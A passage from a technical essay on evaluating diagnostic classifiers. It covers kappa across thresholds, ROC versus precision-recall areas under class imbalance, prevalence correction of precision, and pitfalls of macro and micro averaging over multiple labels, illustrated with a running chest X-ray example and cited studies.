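| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 428 |

Kappa peaks at a threshold of 0.5 for the common finding and 0.7 for the rare one. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 adds 110 true positives and 40 false positives for the common finding, which improves agreement. For the rare finding, the same change adds 11 true positives and 76 false positives, which reduces it.

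Both peaks occur where the model flags roughly as many cases as there are positives (460 against 500 for the common finding, 49 against 50 for the rare one). This is typical but not guaranteed. The maximum possible kappa falls as the proportion of cases flagged moves away from the proportion that are positive, so kappa can be high only when the two are fairly close.

The threshold also affects kappa more for the rare finding, where lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 cuts kappa by more than half. For the common finding, any threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 gives a kappa of at least 0.70.

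### Lines of equal kappa

Lovell and colleagues also showed that, at a fixed prevalence, points in the ROC plot with the same kappa form a straight line, because the numerator and denominator of the formula are both linear in t and f. For the common finding, these lines are parallel to the diagonal because kappa equals t − f.

For the rare finding they fan out. The line for a kappa of 0 is the diagonal itself, with a slope of 1, and the lines become steeper as kappa rises, up to a slope of 19 for a kappa of 1. If we extend them beyond the plot, they all meet at

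t = f = −p/(1 − 2p),

which is −0.056 for the rare finding, just outside the bottom left corner. (Lovell and colleagues print the coordinates of this point in the wrong order, but their equation for the lines leads to it.)

Very different models can lie on the same line. For the rare finding, a model that finds 13 of the 50 patients with no false alarms has a kappa of 0.40, and so does a model that finds all 50 with 124 false alarms.

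The fan also shows how kappa relates to two simpler measures, J and accuracy. Lines of equal J always have a slope of 1, and lines of equal accuracy have a slope of (1 − p)/p, which is 19 for the rare finding. Kappa therefore ranks operating points almost as J does near the diagonal and almost as accuracy does near the perfect corner.

To find the highest kappa on an ROC curve, imagine a ruler that pivots on the meeting point and swings upwards from the diagonal. The last point of the curve that it touches has the highest kappa. For the rare finding this is (0.02, 0.60), where the ruler has a slope of 8.7. The curve itself has a slope of 15 just before this point and 2.75 just after it. Kaymak and colleagues obtained the same condition with calculus: at the peak of a smooth curve, the slope is

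1 + (1 − 2p)(t − f)/[p + (1 − 2p)f].

At a prevalence of one half, the second term disappears and kappa peaks where the ROC curve has a slope of 1. For a rarer finding, the slope at the peak is greater than 1, so the peak lies further left.

### The threshold with the highest kappa

If a model is calibrated, its scores are true probabilities, and a short calculation gives the threshold that maximises kappa. Suppose the model flags one more small group of patients, a share ε of all cases, and each of them has a probability r of being positive. Observed agreement on positives rises by rε and chance agreement on positives by pε, so kappa's numerator grows by 2(r − p)ε. The denominator can be written as p + (1 − 2p)q, so it grows by (1 − 2p)ε. Adding the group raises kappa if the first change is more than κ times the second, which means

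r > p + κ(1 − 2p)/2.

At the peak, no further group can raise kappa. The best threshold is therefore

p + κ*(1 − 2p)/2,

where κ* is the highest kappa the model can reach.

The formula is circular, because finding κ* requires knowing the best threshold. *Binary Classification with Karmic, Threshold-Quasi-Concave Metrics* (2018) describes this circularity as the general case. Accuracy is an exception, because its best threshold is one half whatever the data. *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints* (2022) proves the result behind the formula, which applies to every measure that is a ratio of two weighted sums of the counts. For any such measure, a classifier that is best on a suitable weighted sum is also best on the ratio.

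In practice, an evaluator can compute kappa at every threshold and take the highest. Another way is to apply the formula repeatedly, using the kappa from each new threshold. For the rare finding, we start at a score threshold of 0.5, where kappa is 0.40 and the formula gives a minimum probability of 0.23 for flagging a patient. We compare this with the actual share of positives in each range of scores. The share is 44% for scores between 0.7 and 0.9 and 13% for scores between 0.5 and 0.7, so the threshold moves up to 0.7. Kappa is now 0.59, and the formula gives a minimum probability of 0.31. The same patients remain flagged, so the search stops at 0.7.

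The probability threshold (0.31) differs from the score threshold (0.7) because the scores in the example are not calibrated. They couldn't be calibrated for both findings, since the same score corresponds to a much higher probability for the common finding than for the rare one. Using 0.31 as the score threshold would give a kappa of about 0.25 instead of 0.59.

For a rare finding, the formula places the best threshold a fraction κ* of the way from the prevalence to one half, so a model with a higher κ* has a higher best threshold. This threshold is never above one half, and it is always above the prevalence if the model does better than chance, because κ* and 1 − 2p are then both positive. By comparison, J is highest when a calibrated model flags everyone whose probability is above the prevalence.

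Every probability threshold implies a view of how bad the two errors are. Flagging patients at a probability of 0.31 or more minimises the total harm if a miss is 0.69/0.31, or 2.2, times as bad as a false alarm. At a prevalence of 5%, the implied costs for different models are:

| Highest kappa the model reaches | Best probability threshold | Implied cost of a miss relative to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
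| close to 0 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 6.1 |
| 0.40 | 0.23 | 3.3 |
| 0.60 | 0.32 | 2.1 |
| 0.80 | 0.41 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

The patients and the disease are the same in every row, so the relative harm of a miss should be the same too. Hand's complaint about the AUC is similar, because how well a model performs has no bearing on how much a missed diagnosis harms a patient. J avoids this dependence on the model, but, as *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) explains, using it by default weights errors in inverse proportion to how common each class is, so for the rare finding a miss counts as much as 19 false alarms. Neither measure can replace a threshold based on the clinical harm of each kind of error.

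Holzmann and Klar (2024) show in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* that as positives become rarer, the classifier with the highest kappa finds a smaller share of them. In one example, the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with means two standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of 0.92. At the threshold that maximises kappa, sensitivity is 60% at a prevalence of 10%, 31% at 1% and 13% at 0.1%.

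They also used real data on 150,000 borrowers, of whom 6.7% fell seriously behind on payments. On the fifth of the data they kept for testing, kappa peaked at a threshold of 0.238 for a random forest and 0.233 for a gradient boosting model (two methods that combine many decision trees). The formula gives 0.243 for both. For logistic regression, the peak was at 0.135 but the formula gives 0.180, which may mean its probabilities were less accurate.

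When Holzmann and Klar removed four fifths of the positives, leaving 1.4% of cases positive, the peaks matched the formula less closely. The peaks for the two tree-based methods were at 0.126 and 0.151, while the formula gives about 0.10. Some of this gap could be noise, because only about 400 positives were left in the test set. Sensitivity at the peak fell from 48% to 21% for the random forest and to 18% for gradient boosting.

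Their remedy is a "robust" kappa, which adds a constant d to the denominator and rescales the result so that a perfect model still gets 1. Robust kappa is a weighted average of kappa and J, and a larger d moves it closer to J. For the rare finding, it still peaks at a score threshold of 0.7 with d = 0.2, but the peak moves to 0.5 with d = 0.5. This prevents sensitivity from collapsing in cases like their normal example. But someone has to choose d, and since that choice indirectly sets how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, it would be clearer to state that directly.

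### The area under the kappa curve

Kaymak and colleagues proposed summarising the kappa curve by the area under it when kappa is plotted against the false positive rate, which they call the AUK. Guessing gives an AUK of 0, and at a prevalence of one half the AUK equals AUC − 0.5. At other prevalences the two have no such simple relation, and models with the same AUC can have different AUKs.

They wanted a measure that depends on how rare the positives are, unlike the AUC, and that needs no assumptions about costs, unlike Hand's H-measure. They also see it as an advantage that kappa favours correct classifications of the rarer class. To illustrate this, they compare three classifiers that are all 95% accurate but have kappas of 0.59, 0.64 and 0.68. However, the share of positives also rises, from 6% to 7% to 8%, so the three classifiers can't have been tested on the same cases, which makes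 the comparison weaker than it looks.

The original model and its rival have the same AUC (0.926), so both have a kappa area of 0.426 on the common finding. On the rare finding, the original's area is slightly larger (0.143 versus 0.138), as it should be if false alarms have to be few.

These areas are hard to interpret without knowing the maximum, which depends on prevalence. A perfect model would have an area of 0.5 for the common finding but only 0.173 for the rare one. The original model's area of 0.143 for the rare finding is therefore 83% of the maximum, although it looks far worse than the 0.426 for the common finding.

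Kaymak and colleagues tested the measure on a public data set of German credit customers, from which they had deleted members of the smaller class until it made up 11%. They trained a linear regression and a small neural network on 500 customers and tested both on the remaining 268. The two measures ranked the models in opposite orders:

| Model | AUC | Reported area under the kappa curve |
|---|---|---|
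| Linear regression | 0.749 | 0.167 |
| Neural network | 0.719 | 0.175 |

On the original data, where the smaller class made up 30%, the rankings agreed. The reversal shows at most that the two measures can disagree. With only about 30 positives in the test set, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The kappa results that Kaymak and colleagues report are also inconsistent with their own formula. They report that the neural network's kappa peaks at 0.328, where the false positive rate is 0.60 and the sensitivity is 0.928. But 0.328 is 0.928 − 0.60, which is J. With 11% positives, their formula gives a kappa of about 0.11 at that point. The reported areas are also too large. With an AUC of 0.719 and 11% positives, the formula allows an area of at most about 0.133, so the reported ranking may change if the areas are calculated correctly.

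Even when calculated correctly, the kappa area averages kappa over false positive rates that nobody would accept. For the original model on the rare finding, 44% of the area comes from false positive rates above 0.20, where at least 190 healthy people in every 1,000 cases get a false alarm. Only 7% comes from rates up to 0.02, where kappa peaks. The AUC has the same weakness to a greater degree, with 84% of its area above 0.20, but it can be read as the probability of ranking a pair correctly, while the kappa area has no comparable meaning.

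Kaymak and colleagues argue that when costs are unknown, the implicit assumptions in their measure are preferable to the explicit ones in the H-measure. Explicit assumptions seem better, because a reader who disagrees with them can recalculate, whereas the cost ratios implied by kappa are easy to overlook and vary with the model.

### When to report kappa at more than one threshold

Diagnostic studies seldom seem to report kappa at several thresholds. More often, they report an AUC and results at one cut-off, as *Artificial intelligence to detect malignant eyelid tumors from photographic images* does with a cut-off of 0.5. *Automated detection of cribriform growth patterns in prostate histology images* comes closer to a kappa curve. It compares a model that detects a particular growth pattern in prostate tissue with 23 pathologists at thresholds of 0.0125, 0.1 and 0.5. Of the 30 regions where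 no pathologist saw the pattern, the model marked nine as positive at the lowest threshold, three at the middle one and none at the highest, so its agreement with the pathologists varied with the threshold.

Kappa at the default threshold of 0.5 can be very misleading for a model that ranks cases well. Squaring every score in the running example doesn't change the ranking of cases, so the AUC stays the same, but a threshold of 0.5 on the squared scores is equivalent to a threshold of about 0.71 on the original scores. As a result, kappa rises from 0.40 to about 0.59 for the rare finding and falls from 0.72 to about 0.58 for the common one.

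MedGemma recognised no normal X-rays at the default threshold, so its kappa for them could not be above 0. After Wienholt and colleagues lowered the threshold, its J was 0.64. For this J, the conversion formula gives a kappa of 0.64 if half of the X-rays are normal, or 0.29 if a tenth are.

A kappa curve is therefore most useful when researchers have not yet chosen a threshold, or when they want to compare models whose scores are on different scales. It can also show whether a model could agree with the gold standard as closely as a second expert does, and whether a low kappa comes from poor ranking or just from a badly chosen threshold. Researchers should mark the thresholds on the curve, as on an ROC curve, and report the prevalence with it.

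If a hospital has already fixed the threshold, the kappa at that threshold is the one that matters, because a higher kappa elsewhere on the curve doesn't describe the model as the hospital will use it.

Researchers who choose a threshold by its agreement with experts need separate cases to measure that agreement. *Deep learning enables pathologist-like scoring of NASH models*, a study of fatty liver disease, set thresholds that turned a model's continuous scores into pathologists' grades. Kappa for ballooning (swollen liver cells) was 0.70 on the data used to set the thresholds but 0.42 on new data. It also fell for inflammation and fibrosis, though it rose for fat content, from 0.80 to 0.92.

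## Rare findings and the dispute over ROC and precision–recall curves

The model in the running example has an AUC of 0.926 for both findings. At threshold 0.5, 89% of its flags are right for the common finding but only 30% for the rare one. Doctors who follow up the flags would notice this difference, but the AUC doesn't show it. Many machine-learning researchers consider the AUC misleading when positives are rare, which they call class imbalance, and prefer the area under the precision–recall curve. Others think this conclusion rests on a misunderstanding.

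### The precision–recall curve

A precision–recall curve plots precision (the positive predictive value) against recall (sensitivity) for every threshold. The two findings share one ROC curve but have very different precision–recall curves:

| Threshold | Recall | Precision, common finding | Precision, rare finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
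| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Everyone flagged | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

A perfect model reaches the top right corner. A model that guesses has a precision equal to the prevalence at every threshold, so the baseline is 0.50 for the common finding and 0.05 for the rare one. The baseline for the AUC is always 0.5.

The usual summary of the curve is average precision, which the documentation of scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a popular Python library, defines as the sum of

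(increase in recall since the previous threshold) × (precision at this threshold).

For the rare finding, this is 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.61 + 0.22 × 0.30 + 0.08 × 0.19 + 0.06 × 0.11 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.57. For the common finding, it is 0.91.

Davis and Goadrich (2006) pointed out in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that joining the points on a precision–recall plot with straight lines, as on an ROC plot, gives the wrong area. Between thresholds 0.9 and 0.7, the model flags another 15 positives and 19 negatives for the rare finding. Halfway through these additional cases, it has about 22.5 true positives among 32 flags, a precision of 0.70, but a straight line would put it at 0.81. Straight lines give a total area of 0.67, while the correct curve has an area of 0.64 if positives and negatives are evenly mixed between thresholds. The average precision of 0.57 is too low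 because it uses only five thresholds. With all 1,000 scores, it would also be about 0.64.

### The case for precision–recall

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, made the best-known case for switching from ROC to precision–recall curves. They simulated a model on 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, and then on 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives. The ROC curves looked the same, and both passed through a false positive rate of 0.16 and a sensitivity of 0.50. At that point the model had 500 true positives in each dataset, but 160 false positives in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data. Its precision, the share of its flags that were right, was therefore about three quarters in the balanced data and about a quarter in the imbalanced data.

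They also compared two simulated models that both had an AUC of 0.8, although one placed far more positives among its highest scores. That model had a larger area under the precision–recall curve.

Their real example concerned programs that search genomes for the genes of microRNAs, short molecules that regulate other genes. One test set, from a worm, had 111 positives and 13,444 negatives.

| Program | AUC | Precision–recall area |
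|---|---|---|
| RNAmicro | 0.886 | 0.054 |
| MiRFinder | 0.772 | 0.106 |
| ProMiR | 0.711 | 0.035 |
| miPred | 0.707 | 0.024 |
| RNAfold | 0.706 | 0.015 |

RNAmicro has the highest AUC, but MiRFinder has twice its precision–recall area. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe every program except MiRFinder as close to random. That understates RNAmicro's performance, because guessing would give a precision–recall area of only 0.008. The AUC also reflected how hard this test set was. MiRFinder's AUC had been 0.992 on an easier set, whose negatives were shuffled gene sequences.

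The argument assumes that people will act mainly on the model's flags and care little about the cases it correctly leaves alone. This fits a laboratory choosing which candidate genes to test, but it fits medicine less well, where Van Calster and colleagues point out that true negatives are rarely irrelevant. Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, favour precision where an analyst or doctor has limited time to check flags, but add that an airport also needs to know what share of all passengers it will stop. The argument also assumes that prevalence in the test set matches prevalence in use, which it often doesn't.

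### What each area rewards

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out exactly how the two areas differ. Take the score of each positive in turn as the threshold, and note the false positive rate f and the flagged rate q. A share f of the negatives outranks that positive, so

AUC = 1 − (average of f).

At the same threshold, the false flags make up a share (1 − p)f/q of all flags, and precision is one minus this share. Averaging over the positives gives

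precision–recall area = 1 − (1 − p) × (average of f/q).

Apart from the fixed prevalence, the only difference is the division by q. Because q is small at strict thresholds, false positives there reduce the precision–recall area much more than false positives at looser thresholds.

When a negative is ranked just above a positive, swapping the two adds one correctly ordered pair. For the rare finding, this raises the AUC by 1/47,500, or about 0.00002, wherever they are in the ranking. The gain in average precision depends on their position. If the negative is 16th and the positive 17th, just below the 15 positives at the top, swapping them raises average precision by 0.0012. If they are 234th and 235th, it rises by only 0.000016, about one-seventieth as much.

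McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that correcting the higher-scoring mistake always raises the precision–recall area more, but this is not quite true for average precision. Suppose a model ranks four negatives first, then six positives, a negative and a positive. Swapping the fourth negative with the first positive raises the precision at that positive from 1/5 to 1/4, a gain of 0.050. Swapping the last negative with the last positive raises it from 7/12 to 7/11, a gain of 0.053. Such exceptions occur only when a model's highest-scoring cases are mostly negatives, so the theorem is still a good guide for any model likely to be used.

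They conclude that the choice between the two areas should depend on the model's purpose and not on class imbalance. That goes slightly too far, because rarity strengthens the effect. The same comparison for the common finding, with one mistake just below the leading positives and one near threshold 0.3, gives a ratio of about 4, compared with 70 for the rare finding.

They advise using the AUC when the purpose is still unknown or when missed cases are the main danger, as in cancer screening, and the precision–recall area when false positives are expensive, as in choosing molecules for costly drug experiments. For example, the original model and its rival have the same AUC, but on the rare finding the original has an average precision of 0.57 and the rival 0.47, because the original is better at strict thresholds. In a screening programme that has to find 48 of the 50 patients, however, the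 rival produces fewer false alarms. The precision–recall area therefore favours the wrong model for this programme, and the AUC is only a little more helpful, since it rates them equal.

Performance measures often rank models differently when positives are rare. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, ranked 30 models on each of about 600 data sets. Most of the data sets were fairly balanced, and even the two measures that agreed least had an average rank correlation of 0.81. On the four data sets with fewer than 1% positives, many of the correlations were low. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compared methods of predicting missing connections in networks. It also found that the areas under the ROC and precision–recall curves often ranked the methods differently when there were ten negatives for each positive.

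### Groups with different prevalence

The emphasis on high scores can also favour one group of patients over another. If a finding is more common in one group, that group's cases will tend to have higher scores, and correcting mistakes among them will raise the precision–recall area more. McDermott and colleagues prove that if the model is calibrated for the low-prevalence group, then as prevalence in that group approaches zero, the correction that raises the area most will almost certainly involve only cases from the other group.

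They tested the idea in a simulation with two groups, one with a prevalence of 5% and the other 1%, and a starting AUC of about 0.85. In one version, they repeatedly corrected the mistake whose correction would most improve the chosen measure, 50 times in total. In another, they shuffled the ranking slightly at random, kept the best of 15 shuffles, and repeated this 25 times. When they selected by AUC, both groups improved together. When they selected by precision–recall area, the 5% group improved much more, and in the shuffling version the AUC for the 1% group fell. But each group had only 200 cases in the first version and 100 in the second, so the 1% group had about two positives in the first and one in the second. The results were averaged over 20 simulated data sets, but the test is still very stylised.

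The results on real data were mixed. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four public data sets, covering income, reoffending, law students and hospital patients, and compared groups by sex and by race. They checked whether the gap in AUC in favour of the higher-prevalence group was larger for models with a high precision–recall area than for models with a high AUC. There was no consistent pattern where the groups had similar prevalence, but the gap usually went in the predicted direction where prevalence differed more. Across the eight comparisons, the effect grew with the difference in prevalence (rank correlation 0.905). Eight comparisons from four data sets are not much evidence, and the differences in prevalence were far smaller than the fivefold difference in the simulation. The mechanism is real, but the size of its effect in a typical hospital data set remains unclear.

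### Three claims about the AUC

Critics often conflate three claims about the AUC: that it changes with prevalence, that rare findings inflate it, and that it omits information users need.

The ROC curve does not change with prevalence as long as the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated three models on 10,000 cases, of which 1%, 10% or 50% were positive, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each model's typical AUC stayed the same across these prevalences, while the area under its precision–recall curve changed drastically.

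Studies that seem to show otherwise have usually changed the kinds of cases as well as the prevalence. In an earlier example, adding 950 healthy volunteers raised the AUC to 0.963 and lowered the prevalence of the rare finding from 5% to 2.6%. Average precision stayed the same because no volunteer ranked above any positive case. Richardson and colleagues think that easy negatives like these explain reports of inflated AUCs in ecology, where researchers enlarged the study area and so added many places that were obviously unsuitable for a species. In another simulation they criticise, the positives were the top few per cent on a continuous scale, so rarer positives were also more extreme and easier to recognise.

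An AUC can also be high by luck when positives are few. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, found that at extreme imbalance, random guesses with an AUC above 0.5 averaged about 0.75. A test set with a single positive would give the same average, so the problem is the small number of positives rather than their small share of the data.

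The dispute over whether rarity inflates the AUC is partly about what "inflates" means. An inflated value must be higher than the correct one, and the AUC of 0.926 is the correct probability that a random positive outranks a random negative. Average precision is lower because it measures something else. Davis and Goadrich wrote that ROC curves can give an "overly optimistic view" of performance when one class is much larger. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still calls the AUC deceptive under severe imbalance, and *VAE-Inf* (2026) says that abundant normal cases may dominate its value. Van Calster and colleagues, however, see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", and the published version of their paper, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, does not include the precision–recall area in its list of essential measures.

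A reader who takes 0.926 to mean that most flags are right will be misled. Saito and Rehmsmeier blame "an intuitive but wrong interpretation of specificity", so they are closer to their critics than the papers' titles suggest. The stronger claim, that the precision–recall area is better under imbalance, seems to have spread largely by repetition. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that make this claim, of which 167 cited nothing and 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The most frequently cited source was Davis and Goadrich, who discussed the curves but not which area to prefer.

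The AUC does omit information that users need. Suppose a new version of the model halves the false positive rate at threshold 0.5, from 0.10 to 0.05, and is otherwise unchanged. For the rare finding, precision at that threshold rises from 30% to 46%, but the AUC rises only from 0.926 to 0.933. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the AUC for a similar reason, since its method has to limit the share of detections that are false. The AUC would rise by the same small amount for the common finding, so rarity makes the omission more serious but doesn't cause it.

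Richardson and colleagues recommend the partial AUC for people who care mainly about the highest scores. They compared two methods of predicting which parts of an antibody bind to its target. The AUCs were 0.89 and 0.87, and the precision–recall areas were 0.74 and 0.65. The partial AUCs, over false positive rates up to 0.10, differed by 0.07, so most of the larger gap in precision–recall area came from focusing on the top of the ranking rather than from correcting for imbalance. A hospital needs the sensitivity and false positive rate at the threshold it will use, along with the prevalence, to calculate the precision there, because no area gives it.

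### Correcting precision for an enriched test set

If one person in 10,000 has a disease, a test set with the natural prevalence needs about 10,000 labelled negatives for every positive. Researchers therefore often enrich the test set by collecting extra positives or keeping only some of the negatives. If they sample randomly within each class, enrichment doesn't affect the AUC, apart from noise. But it raises precision, because there are fewer negatives per positive that could be falsely flagged, and it also changes kappa.

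The table for the common finding could also come from a test set for the rare finding that was enriched with positive cases. That test set would give a precision of 0.89 and a kappa of 0.72, but at the 5% prevalence the model would meet in use, these would be 0.30 and 0.40. We can correct the precision with the formula for the positive predictive value, pt/[pt + (1 − p)f], taking the true positive rate t and the false positive rate f from the test set, and the prevalence p from the place where the hospital will use the model.

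Brabec and Machlica give an equivalent method that starts from the counts. They multiply the true positives by the prevalence in use divided by the prevalence in the test set, and the false positives by the corresponding ratio for negatives. Here the 410 true positives become 410 × 0.05/0.50 = 41, and the 50 false positives become 50 × 0.95/0.50 = 95, which gives a precision of 41/136, or 0.30.

| Prevalence in use | Precision at threshold 0.7 | Precision at threshold 0.5 |
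|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 5% | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, recommend plotting precision against prevalence in this way. They also show that the ranking of two models by area under the precision–recall curve can reverse between prevalences of 10% and 0.1%, so a ranking from an enriched test set may not hold in practice.

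Correcting the precision at every threshold and then recomputing average precision gives the right value for the new prevalence. Subtracting the baseline from the old value doesn't work, because it leaves 0.41 for the common finding and 0.52 for the rare one, although the model detects both equally well. Siblini and colleagues call the corrected version "calibrated" precision, which is unrelated to calibrated probabilities. On credit card data with 0.17% fraud, their formula gave almost the same areas as averaging over 1,000 random subsamples with the desired prevalence. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) used the same kind of correction to compare a warning system's performance on two collections of intensive-care records, rescaling the number of false alarms in one to match the prevalence in the other.

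In 2018 Brabec and Machlica advised making the test set resemble the real population as closely as possible. Two years later Brabec and colleagues argued against resampling to achieve this, because it throws away information. To bring 500 positives and 500 negatives to a prevalence of 5%, evaluators would have to discard all but 26 of the positives. Keeping every case and correcting the precision for prevalence gives a more reliable estimate.

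The correction can't compensate for a poorly measured false positive rate. At threshold 0.9 the model has no false positives among the common finding's 500 negatives, so the formula gives a precision of 100% at any prevalence. But if the actual false positive rate were 0.6%, about one such test set in 20 would contain no false positives. With that rate, precision would be 72% at a prevalence of 5% and 34% at 1%.

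The formula also assumes that the case mix, and therefore the sensitivity and false positive rate, is the same in use as in the test set. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, provide a rare check against real data, though not from medicine. They used a rule based on sudden price jumps to detect official economic announcements, and compared its detections with the actual release dates. On two sets of dates where 100% and 82% of the candidates were real announcements, precision averaged 0.955. On a third set, where only 10.5% were real, precision was 0.183, and the formula predicted 0.177.

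That prediction used the sensitivity measured on the third set, about 0.66, which an evaluator would not know in advance. Using the first set's sensitivity of 0.90 would have given a predicted precision of about 0.23. This is a noticeable error, but much smaller than the error from expecting a precision of 0.955.

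## Models that assign several labels to one case

When a model is used to detect several findings in the same X-ray, the gold standard is a table with one row per X-ray and one column per finding. *Anatomy-Guided Hybrid CNN–ViT Model with Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, for example, records the true labels of each X-ray as a row of 14 zeros and ones. ROC analysis and Cohen's kappa compare one column of scores with one column of labels, so evaluators must apply them to each column separately and then decide whether and how to combine the results.

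In this section, one model labels the same 1,000 X-rays for both the common and the rare finding from the running example.

### One label at a time

For each label, the evaluator goes through the same steps:

1. Take the model's scores for that label and the matching gold-standard labels, and count the positives and negatives.
2. Draw the ROC curve and compute the AUC.
3. Compute kappa at every threshold.
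4. Choose a threshold for the label, using separate cases.
5. Fill in the two-by-two table at that threshold, and report sensitivity, false positive rate and kappa with the prevalence.

Using a single threshold for all labels is simpler, but it rarely suits every label. In the running example, kappa is highest at a threshold of 0.5 for the common finding and 0.7 for the rare one.

Using one threshold for every label is still common. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested a product that uses a threshold of 0.50 for all seven of its findings. Its sensitivity ranged from 64% for atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) to 91% for fractures. The researchers had only the product's yes-or-no answers, so they couldn't check whether a lower threshold would have found more of the atelectasis.

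A 2019 competition on Grand Challenge, a website for medical imaging contests, also fixed the threshold at 0.5 for eight eye labels and ranked entries by the average of kappa, F1 and AUC. Entrants could get around the fixed threshold by rescaling each label's scores so that its best threshold became 0.5. This rescaling leaves the label's AUC unchanged.

### Macro, weighted and micro averages

Fourteen AUCs are hard to compare with another model's fourteen, so researchers usually average them. There are three common ways to do it.

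- The macro average is the plain mean of the labels' results. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) describes it as giving each class equal weight whatever its prevalence.
- The prevalence-weighted average weights each label by its number of positives.
- The micro average puts all case–label pairs into one long list, as if they were cases of a single finding, and computes the measure once.

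With both thresholds at 0.5, the running example gives:

| | Common finding | Rare finding | Macro | Weighted | Micro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.926 |
| Kappa | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The weighted kappa is close to the common finding's because 500 of the 550 positives belong to it. (This has nothing to do with Cohen's weighted kappa for ordered grades.)

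A macro average describes the individual labels fairly well when their results are similar. For example, *Deep learning–based CT lesion analysis and radiological burden stratification* gives AUCs of 0.961, 0.942, 0.928, 0.891 and 0.872 for five signs of pneumonia, with a mean of 0.919.

A macro AUC can also hide where an improvement came from. Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*, worked with photographs of both eyes of each patient. Earlier researchers had mostly copied the patient's diagnoses onto both eyes, although many patients have a disease in only one. Labelling each eye separately raised the macro AUC over eight labels from 0.884 to 0.911. The AUC for hypertensive retinopathy (damage from high blood pressure) rose from 0.748 to 0.900, which added 0.019 to the eight-label average,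 or about 70% of the total improvement.

Macro averages are comparable only if they cover the same labels. In *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding*, Wald, Hamamci and colleagues (2025) compared their chest CT model with a rival whose developers had averaged over only 16 of the data set's 18 abnormalities, so they left the same two out of their own average.

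### The pooling trap

Suppose a model ignores the image and gives every X-ray a score of 0.5 for the common finding and 0.05 for the rare one. These scores don't distinguish between patients, so for each label the AUC is 0.5 and kappa is 0 at any threshold. The micro AUC, however, is 0.78.

Pooling the two labels produces 550 positives and 1,450 negatives, and therefore 797,500 positive–negative pairs:

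| Positive from | Negative from | Pairs | Which scores higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common finding | Common finding | 250,000 | Tie |
| Common finding | Rare finding | 475,000 | Positive |
| Rare finding | Common finding | 25,000 | Negative |
| Rare finding | Rare finding | 47,500 | Tie |

If ties count as half, the micro AUC is (475,000 + 148,750)/797,500, or 0.78. All the wins come from comparing a patient's score for the common finding with a score for the rare one, so the model gets credit for giving the more common finding higher scores.

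Kappa has the same problem. At threshold 0.3, the model flags everyone for the common finding and no one for the rare one. The pooled table has 500 true positives, 500 false positives, 50 false negatives and 950 true negatives, so observed agreement is 0.725. Pooled prevalence is 0.275 and the pooled flagged rate is 0.5, which makes chance agreement 0.50 and kappa 0.45. This chance agreement is what a guesser would achieve by randomly flagging half of all case–label pairs, regardless of the label. Anyone who knows which finding is common can do better without looking at an image. Calculated separately, chance agreement is 0.50 for the common finding and 0.95 for the rare one. The model's observed agreement is the same as chance for each finding, so both kappas are 0.

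Pooling can also make a good model look bad. Suppose we lower the example model's scores for the common finding until they are all below its scores for the rare one, keeping their order. Each label's AUC is still 0.926, but the micro AUC drops to 0.38. In nearly 63% of the pairs, the two scores are for different findings. The order of those scores matters only if someone will compare scores across findings, for instance by working through one list of all possible findings in order of score.

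The trap also appears in real data. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* gives the four counts for nine labels in 1,470 patients, nearly all of them outpatients. Those counts lead to these kappas:

| Label | Positives | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cardiopulmonary findings | 1,207 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Enlarged heart | 116 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
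| Nodules | 65 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Interstitial markings | 61 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Pleural effusion | 20 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Linear atelectasis | 15 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Consolidation | 14 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Tuberculosis | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pneumothorax | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

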